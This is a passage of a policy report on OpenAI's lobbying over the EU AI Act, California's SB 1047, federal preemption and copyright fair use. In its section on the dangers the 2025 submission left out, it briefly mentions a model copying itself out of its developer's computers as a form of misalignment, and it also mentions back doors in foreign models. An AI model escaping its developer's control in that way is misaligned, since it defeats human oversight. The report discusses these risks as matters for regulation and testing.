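The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". OpenAI also wanted to exempt changes that made a system safer, such as an update to catch new kinds of hate speech. If such a change turned out to harm people, the provider would have to reverse it and get an assessment before trying again. OpenAI accepted that a system that decides whom to hire should be high-risk, but argued that one that helps an employer write a job advertisement or a teacher draft exam questions should not be.

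| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The AI Act as enacted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable |
| Use disclosure rules for realistic AI-generated content | Disclosure rules, with no high-risk label for producing such content |
| Exempt safety updates from reassessment | No general exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment do not count |
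| Narrow the high-risk categories in employment and education | An exemption for many systems that do not materially influence decisions |

Perrigo compared the white paper with the negotiating position that the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That text no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave providers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large quantities of data) a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

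It is harder to tell how much of this was due to OpenAI. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same result. The US government had too, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). American officials warned that suppliers of general-purpose AI might know little about how customers used it. OpenAI argued nearly the opposite, that it could see how customers used GPT-3 and already stopped abuse.

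The enacted law spared OpenAI the high-risk label but imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models with "systemic risk". *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes this category as covering models with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. This is closer to what Altman described to the Senate than the 2022 drafts were, because the strictest duties depend on a model's power. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

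Perrigo contrasted the lobbying with OpenAI's public calls for regulation, but most of the lobbying came first. OpenAI wrote the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. Its 2023 essay on superintelligence would also have exempted existing systems from licences and audits. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum. This criticism is only partly fair, because the white paper proposed making assessment and mitigation conditions of the exemption. However, it did not propose stricter rules for the more dangerous models that OpenAI expected to build.

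### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to TIME. He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. He again objected to the high-risk category, which might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4, but he did not think the law was inherently flawed.

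Altman also said the draft would over-regulate, but that he had heard it would "get pulled back". Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the Parliament's work on the law, replied that he did not see any dilution coming soon, The Star's *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) reported. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called the remark an attempt at blackmail, according to Malay Mail (2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

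"Blackmail" is too strong a word for a conditional remark by someone who had just promised to try to comply. Still, a warning about withdrawal puts pressure on legislators even when it is sincere. OpenAI stayed in the EU, and its help page *EU AI Act* explains that the company publishes summaries of its training data, as the law requires.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the computing threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order.

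A model had to meet both conditions to be covered. A run on 30,000 chips for 100 days, like the one in the earlier licensing example, uses 72 million chip-hours and slightly exceeds 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour it would cost $144 million, so the bill would cover the model. If the price fell to $1.30, the same run would cost $93.6 million and the developer would be exempt. A state agency would have reset the computing threshold each year from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

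The bill also covered models that a company made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human supervision, and a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

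Before training began, the developer would have needed:

- protection against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers;
- the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model that it controlled;
- a written safety plan with tests for critical harm and conditions for a shutdown, of which it would publish a redacted version.

The shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, so a developer could still have published a model's weights if it took reasonable care over the risks. Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents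 to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations. A company that had spent $200 million would risk up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to damages. A court could compare a developer's safety plan with those of similar developers to judge whether it had taken reasonable care.

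Under SB 1047, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance, but it could not have licensed anyone, and no official would have had to approve a model. Wiener had already given up a stronger regulator, a proposed Frontier Model Division to oversee AI safety. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reported that amendments removed the division after industry pushback.

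### OpenAI's letter of August 2024

OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on 21 August in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued mainly that the federal government should regulate them. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, he wrote, and federal agencies had the expertise and resources to deal with them. States would compete with those agencies for a small number of specialists. A single federal policy, unlike a patchwork of state laws, would also help the United States keep its lead over countries like China, he argued.

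Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. In her own letter, Lofgren wrote that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to in this case (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so opposition extended beyond AI companies.

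Kwon left some subjects to the states, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and suggested that states help build data centres and power plants. He did not mention licensing, which Altman had defended in the Senate fifteen months earlier. He also did not ask Congress to preempt state laws.

### The replies

Wiener responded that OpenAI did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right. Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but he did not call any of the developers' duties unworkable or say how he would change them.

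The next day, two former OpenAI employees responded in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Newsom and legislative leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They argued that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments it made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. In their view, the main difference was that the bill would hold companies to their promises. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

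They had fallen out with OpenAI, but readers can check their argument against the documents. OpenAI's July 2023 commitments resembled parts of SB 1047, but the bill went further by requiring annual audits and a shutdown capability and by imposing penalties. OpenAI could reasonably have objected that a company may sincerely intend to keep a promise and still not want a state attorney general to sue over it, but Kwon did not raise that objection in his letter.

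Saunders and Kokotajlo also pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. OpenAI would still have been covered if it moved to Texas, unless it gave up its Californian customers. They thought the threatened exodus was contrived, and recalled that OpenAI had given a similar warning about Europe and then stayed.

They contrasted OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a statement supporting the bill.

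### Was a federal law on the way?

Kwon had a good point about expertise. The federal government holds the classified research on biological and nuclear weapons, and a state board would struggle to judge whether a model's answers gave real help to someone building such a weapon. The bill partly addressed this by requiring the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

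His comparison with the telephone and the internet was weaker. He wrote that the federal government primarily regulates both, but state commissions have long regulated local telephone service, and California has its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality.

The argument also depended on having a federal law to defer to, and none was close to passing. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate frontier models, and named three that OpenAI had endorsed. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The CREATE AI Act would have widened access to computing power and other research resources, and the NSF AI Education Act would have paid for training. None would have required a frontier developer to test a model or withhold a dangerous one, and none became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

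Blumenthal and Hawley had published a stricter federal proposal, a licensing outline, in 2023. It was the closest proposal in Congress to what Altman had requested, but Kwon did not mention it. Saunders (2024) recommended the outline's independent oversight body and transparency requirements to the Senate in September 2024.

He did cite Biden's executive order, which imposed a real reporting duty, but Trump revoked it within five months of the letter. The law blog Inside Global Tech predicted that SB 1047 would serve as a de facto national standard because Congress had not acted.

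Under its own terms, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Someone who preferred federal rules could therefore have supported the bill as a stopgap. The best reason not to support it is that other states might have passed different versions before Congress acted, and companies would then have had to comply with all of them. In August 2024 there was no federal law, and conflicting state laws were still only a prediction.

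The letter preceded the presidential election by eleven weeks. While Biden was president, OpenAI was already arguing for federal control over a patchwork of state laws and citing competition with China. Trump's victory therefore cannot explain why the company adopted those arguments, though it may explain how the company later used them.

### SB 1047 and the models in the 2023 essay

OpenAI's essay on superintelligence proposed that regulation start above a threshold but, unlike SB 1047, gave no number for it. The two can be compared on most other points.

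| Subject | OpenAI's essay, May 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A significant level of capability, or of resources such as computing power | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Models below it | No licences or audits | No duties |
| Harm to prevent | Existential risk | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage or comparable harm |
| Permission | Licences and limits on deployment | No licence, but a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
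| Outside checks | Inspections and audits | Annual independent audits |
| Security | An authority could set the level | The developer takes reasonable precautions |
| Tracking | Computing power and energy use | Cloud companies identify customers who buy enough to train a covered model |
| Pace of development | A possible yearly cap on capability | No cap |

A superintelligence would almost certainly have met the bill's definition, unless one could be trained for under $100 million. On nearly every line of the table, the bill required less of developers than the essay had proposed. OpenAI could not have opposed SB 1047 for being stricter than the company's own proposals for the most powerful systems.

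But the bill would also have covered weaker models. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. The next generation or two of ordinary commercial models would probably cross that threshold long before anyone built a superintelligence. The essay proposed reserving strict rules for systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", so OpenAI could have argued that the threshold was too low.

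Kwon did not make this argument, which would have been awkward because *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had three OpenAI co-authors, had mentioned the same figure. He objected to California as the regulator, and that objection would have applied equally to a bill with a threshold ten times higher.

### What OpenAI supported in 2024

On 29 August, eight days after the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which was housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave officials a chance to test unreleased models, which SB 1047 would not have done.

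The agreements were voluntary, however, and the institute could not block a release. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements with both companies were still in effect, after the government renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

That August, OpenAI also backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. The bill concerned deepfakes, an area Kwon had left to the states. OpenAI had also preferred disclosure in its European white paper. In both places, it accepted rules on what its products did in public more readily than rules on the models themselves.

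### The veto

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate approved the final version soon afterwards, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's reasons differed from OpenAI's. Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when someone used it for a basic task. This objection also conflicted with OpenAI's essay, since a rule that exempts everything below a threshold has the same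 weakness.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that Newsom had not raised his criticisms of SB 1047 while there was still time to amend it. He said the veto left the most powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, given "Congress's continuing paralysis" over technology. Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the next year.

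## The March 2025 request for federal preemption

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and after Newsom vetoed it, the company asked for federal protection against all state bills like it. It made the request on 13 March 2025 in a 15-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Trump had ordered the plan in January to keep the United States dominant in AI. Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, put preemption first among five sets of proposals. The others concerned export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

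### The Economic Blueprint of January 2025

OpenAI had offered a version of the same exchange two months earlier, a week before Trump took office, in *AI in America* (2025), which it called its Economic Blueprint. The document compared AI with the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag, and OpenAI blamed such rules for stunting the British industry. The company credited the US government with helping American carmakers by "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules", and wanted the same for frontier models.

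The history of car regulation only partly supports OpenAI's position. States still register cars and license drivers. In 1966 Congress stopped states from setting their own safety standards for new vehicles, but only where a mandatory federal standard took their place. OpenAI's blueprint proposed no mandatory federal standard for frontier models.

OpenAI proposed a "defined, voluntary pathway" for companies to work with the government on testing their models. In return, federal preemption would exempt them from state rules "on the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle". If a federal agency tested models for help with biological weapons, for instance, a state could not impose its own biological weapons rules on a participating company, but it could still regulate how chatbots treat children. OpenAI did not say how much an agency would have to do to count as "handling"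 a risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that OpenAI conceded very little and requested total preemption of state safety rules. The request was narrower than that, since the blueprint covered only risks that national security agencies would deal with, but the complaint about concessions is fair. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the proposal "a fully optional safe harbor" in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*. A safe harbor protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, and OpenAI had named hardly any.

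The blueprint also praised the states as "laboratories for democracy" that could try out AI in education and healthcare. By March, OpenAI's tone had changed. Lehane listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, arguing that they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. This is probably right, but it applies just as much to federal law, so it is an argument for lighter regulation at every level and not for federal over state regulation.

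### What companies would give and receive

In the March submission, Lehane proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership". Companies would work with a federal office "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and keep it informed about the risks and capabilities of AI. In exchange, the private sector would get relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. Participating companies would receive:

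- tools and classified intelligence to help them deal with national security threats;
- easier routes to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for any information they shared;
- liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

Lehane cited SB 1047 as his example of such a regulation. Newsom had vetoed that bill more than five months earlier, so the request must have been aimed at its successors.

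The scope of the relief was unclear. Most of the 781 bills did not concern the security of frontier models, so relief from all of them would have been far broader than the preemption in the last item. The narrower reading is more likely, because that item contains the specific request. But "liability protections including preemption" implies other protections too, which Lehane did not list. They might have included immunity from lawsuits by people a model had harmed.

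If Congress had accepted the proposal and California had then passed a bill like SB 1047, only developers outside the federal partnership would have had to follow the state's rules on audits, shutdowns and incident reports. Nearly every developer would therefore have joined, unless joining was more burdensome than following California's rules.

The benefit to the public would depend on the terms of membership, and Lehane set no minimum. He did not say which tests a company must allow, how long before release it must share a model, or whether it must fix a problem that officials found. If one briefing a year were enough, companies would get valuable legal protection while doing very little in return. Congress could have required more, such as full access to each model two months before release, which would have made the exchange worth considering as a substitute for state rules.

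OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test its major models before release, without any preemption in return. Offering preemption might have brought in companies that had no such agreement, but OpenAI would have received legal protection for something it was already doing.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could support the company's main request but not grant it.

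### Who could stop a release

The Commerce Department and Trump's "AI Czar", David Sacks, would oversee the federal office. Lehane suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as this office, a single "front door" through which AI companies could reach experts across the government. It could test American and foreign models, offer secure sites for experiments, coordinate technical standards and pass on classified intelligence.

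The proposal did not give the AI Safety Institute power to demand a model, order a change, impose a fine or block a release. Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the framework would not set rules. He also reported that the administration had gutted the institute through mass firings, so even its ability to advise was in doubt.

| Question | Altman's agency, May 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 | OpenAI's federal office, March 2025 |
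|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer take part? | Yes, above a threshold | Yes, above a threshold | No |
| Does anyone outside the company check its conduct? | Yes, independent auditors | Yes, independent auditors | Only if the company volunteers |
| What if tests show a model is dangerous? | The agency could refuse or revoke a licence | Release would be illegal if the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could sue | The developer decides |

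If the office found that a new model gave real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, it could warn the developer and explain which groups were seeking such help. The developer might well hold the model back, out of conscience or for fear of losing its government contracts. But if the developer released the model anyway, the office could do nothing under OpenAI's proposal, and the developer's participation would have exempted it from any state law that could have stopped the release.

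### The dangers in the submission

Lehane warned that frontier models could worsen cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He also warned that China might steal American companies' secrets, including model weights, that Chinese models might contain back doors, and that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. All of these threats come from criminals, terrorists or a hostile state.

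The document does not mention loss of control, misalignment or superintelligence. A model is misaligned when it pursues objectives that violate human intent or set boundaries. In May 2023, Altman had wanted models to pass a test for one of the more alarming forms of misalignment, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers. Lehane did not ask for such a test, though the proposed office might have run one if officials had classed it as a matter of national security.

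The request describes AGI as something the country was approaching and as a source of prosperity. OpenAI wanted people to have "freedom of intelligence", which meant access to AGI and protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In its public summary, OpenAI (2025) replaced "AGI" in that sentence with "AI as it advances".

OpenAI expected rapid progress. According to Lehane, the cost of using a given level of AI capability fell about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a task that cost $1,000 would cost $1 three years later. He also wrote that computers had once taken about 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark and now took one or two. OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence had cited rapid progress as a reason to create an international inspectorate, but in 2025 Lehane treated such progress purely as good news.

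OpenAI's audience partly explains this silence. The White House had asked how to keep America ahead, and a company lobbying a president will emphasise what he cares about, so the silence is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believed. But the administration was evidently willing to discuss the subject, and OpenAI could have raised it without giving offence. In its own plan in July, the administration wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommended research on controlling them.

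### The case for preemption

Just Security compared the submissions and found that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had asked for preemption, like OpenAI. Anthropic and others wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it a firmer basis in law.

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, made one of the fullest arguments for preemption. Their main example was New York's RAISE Act, a bill that would have required large developers to undergo an annual third-party inspection. They argued that if a handful of states passed similar laws, different auditors in different states would judge developers by different measures. Terms such as "reasonable care" would add to the problem, since trial courts in each state would have to work out what they meant for AI.

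State requirements can differ without conflicting. If one state wants incident reports within three days and another within fifteen, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three. It would face a true conflict if one state required it to publish all its safety tests and another banned it from publishing those on biological weapons. Frazier and Thierer give an example of expensive duplication. Five separate audits at $2 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 1 per cent of a $1 billion training budget, though the delays might matter more than the fees.

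They also worried about small companies, which find it harder than large ones to comply with many different state laws. They cited Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who signed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and urged Congress to replace such laws with a single national approach. Differing state laws are a serious problem for a startup that sells hiring software in twenty states. But OpenAI's specific request concerned frontier model security, so it would have left Colorado's law in place. A bill like SB 1047, with its $100 million threshold, would have exempted nearly all startups.

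The argument about democracy is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how many states legislate. A developer cannot easily build a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone, including people elsewhere who cannot vote for its legislators. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts warned that California could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country. Federal rules would come from Congress, whose members are elected by voters in every state.

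Roberts also thought states were poorly equipped to handle national security, as Kwon had argued in his letter on SB 1047. Federal expertise is a good reason for federal testing, but a weaker reason to override state requirements that don't depend on secret information, such as publishing a safety plan or protecting employees who report dangers.

Even Roberts expected the law to be hard to write. Congress would have to define AI, and a loose definition might void rules on older technologies. He suggested preempting only state rules on the training, testing and deployment of frontier models, and letting states regulate uses such as screening job applicants. He admitted that the two categories might be difficult to separate in practice.

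### The missing federal rule and the 781 bills

The main objection to OpenAI's proposal is that it would have freed participating developers from state duties on frontier model security without creating any new federal ones. Preemption usually attracts support because companies still have to follow federal rules in place of the state ones.

Some supporters accepted this openly. Frazier and Thierer thought Congress might eventually add light rules, such as minimum transparency standards, but called those details "secondary" to immediately taking the power away from the states. Whether that order is acceptable depends on how soon dangerous models are expected. If they are decades away, a few years without rules would do little harm. But Lehane had told the White House that America was approaching AGI, which makes a gap in regulation harder to defend.

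In March 2025 the loss would have been hypothetical, because no state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier models. The patchwork was hypothetical too. Lehane's evidence for it was a count of 781 bills from a tracker run by the consulting firm MultiState. TechCrunch's *US lawmakers have already introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025* (2025) described the bills as pending "in the U.S.", while Lehane described them as bills in the states. The difference may matter, since such totals sometimes include bills in Congress. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Regulation Said to be “Out of Control”* (2025) had reported 636 state bills and 107 federal ones that February.

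A greater problem is that MultiState counted bills using a broad definition of "AI-related". According to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the term covers self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and even money to attract AI investment. The bills described as threats to American innovation therefore included some that subsidized AI investment.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined a later version of the claim in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He estimated that about 40 per cent of the bills were not really about AI. Around 90 per cent of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers, and about 80 per cent of state bills never become law. Applying his proportions to OpenAI's figure gives a rough idea of the true burden:

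781 bills × 0.6 about AI × 0.1 with requirements for developers ≈ 47 bills

47 bills × 0.2 enacted ≈ 9 laws

Not all of those nine would concern frontier models. Adler asked critics who believed state laws would contradict each other to identify the contradictions instead of citing the number of bills.

Totals for the whole year vary widely depending on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the highest count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) takes one count from a Vanderbilt University database and another from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which lists only general rules for the private sector.

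| Count for 2025 | Bills | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, all AI-related bills | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt, to 11 August (Winters and Weiland) | 1,065 | 219 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, bills affecting private companies | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP, general private-sector rules, to July (Winters and Weiland) | 56 | 6 |

By late November, MultiState had found 136 new laws. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes and only 26 placed duties on private developers or on businesses that used AI. Just one of the 26, California's SB 53, set safety rules for frontier developers.

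These figures undermine OpenAI's use of the number 781, but they do not settle whether Congress should preempt state laws. One demanding California law could affect every frontier developer in the country, even if the other 49 states passed nothing. OpenAI would have made a better argument by relying on that possibility and leaving out the total.

### Infrastructure and government adoption

Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI asked the government to do much more. To pay for data centres, Lehane supported a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. He proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to expand power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines, and special economic zones with faster permits and exemptions from environmental review. One of the few compulsory duties in the document would have required AI companies to give public universities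 meaningful amounts of computing power. Lehane also called the government's own use of AI "unacceptably low". Security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, so he wanted a faster process for AI tools. He also asked for faster security clearances for AI laboratories and public money to build custom models trained on classified data. Under these proposals, the government would have become a large customer of OpenAI and made its infrastructure cheaper while also evaluating its models.

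### What OpenAI got in the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Like OpenAI, the plan was critical of state regulation and described AI development as a race. But it did not ask Congress for preemption, and it said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

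Instead, the White House told federal agencies that fund AI to consider a state's regulations when awarding money, and they could limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work, and the Federal Trade Commission would review Biden-era investigations that might burden AI innovation.

None of this would release a developer from a state law. A state that risked losing a $50 million grant might repeal a safety rule, but companies would have to obey the rule until it did. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warned clients that the administration's tools might not free them from the growing body of state and local AI regulation.

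OpenAI did better on its other requests, as the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows.

| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | The Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state rules on frontier model security | No; agencies could limit some funding to states |
| Liability protection for participating companies | No; only a review of federal trade cases |
| A federal office to test models with companies | Largely; CAISI would lead tests for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with developers |
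| Tests of foreign models for back doors | Yes |
| Relief from environmental review for AI infrastructure | Yes, for data centre projects that normally have no significant environmental effect |
| Wider use of AI in government | Yes, including access to frontier language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit |

The plan left out copyright, according to Good Morning America. It included quicker permits and more government use of AI, as OpenAI had requested, but other respondents had also asked for these, so their inclusion cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

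The plan had not met OpenAI's main request, and in its next submission, in October 2025, OpenAI again asked the White House to work with Congress on preemption for companies that partnered with CAISI. The request now covered state laws on frontier model "security and safety", where the March text had mentioned only security. OpenAI added that federal regulation should not get ahead of agreed technical standards, and that any new federal rules should expire unless renewed. It also reused the phrase "laboratories for democracy" and suggested that states concentrate on matters such as child safety, AI education and worker training.

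The threat to withhold money seems to have had little effect on the states. Trump repeated it in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, but six months later Fortune (2026) found no indication that the White House had cut any state's funding or sued a state over its AI law. By then, state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

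## The March 2025 arguments on fair use and competition with China

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI requested preemption and also asked the White House to defend the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Lehane's main justification was competition with China. He wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

His argument has three premises:

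1. Training is fair use, because a model learns patterns from existing works, creates something new and does not reduce the value of the originals.
2. Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever American courts decide.
3. If American developers lose fair use, they will lose the data, and China will win.

He concluded that the government should protect fair use. The first premise is about the law and the other two are predictions, so a judge could accept both predictions and still rule that training infringes copyright.

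Lehane's requests were modest. He asked officials to keep other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, to release more government data and to intervene in lawsuits that threatened "pro-innovation principles". He did not ask Congress to change the Copyright Act. He criticised the European Union for letting rights holders opt out of data mining, and Britain for considering a similar rule.

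### The lawsuits OpenAI faced

OpenAI was a defendant in many of those lawsuits. The Authors Guild sued it in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

The submission came at a bad time for AI developers. On 11 February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a search tool. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the ruling as the first American decision on whether fair use covers training data. Two weeks after Lehane wrote to the White House, a judge also allowed the Times case to proceed, as OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright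 case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) reported.

### How courts decide fair use

The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose;
- the nature of the original, since a novel gets more protection than a list of sports results;
- how much of the original the user copied;
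- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that showed users only snippets, which were a poor substitute for the books. That decision binds Judge Stein, and OpenAI relies on it heavily.

Training also involves copying whole works. A developer collects text, converts it into numbers and uses it to adjust a model until the model predicts text well. The public never sees the copies, but the finished model can write articles and stories that compete with the ones it learned from. The main legal dispute is whether that competition counts as harm to the market.

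### The rulings on AI training

Federal judges decided three major cases on AI training in 2025.

| Case | What the developer copied | Purpose | Market harm | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, February | Westlaw's summaries of legal points | Much the same as the original's | Ross wanted to replace Westlaw | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 23 June | Bought and pirated books | Transformative | None from training that the law recognises | Training fair, pirated library not |
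| *Kadrey v. Meta*, 25 June | Pirated books | Transformative | Possible, but the authors gave no evidence | Fair use |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared training to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books, according to a summary in the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. He would not count "an explosion of competing works" as harm. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books, even if it later trained models on them. The company settled the case for $1.5 billion in September 2025.

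Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California criticised his reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Chhabria thought that teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that one person could use to produce countless competing works. He expected training without permission to be illegal in most cases, because generated books and articles could flood the market, a harm he called "market dilution". Meta won only because the thirteen authors suing it had barely raised the issue.

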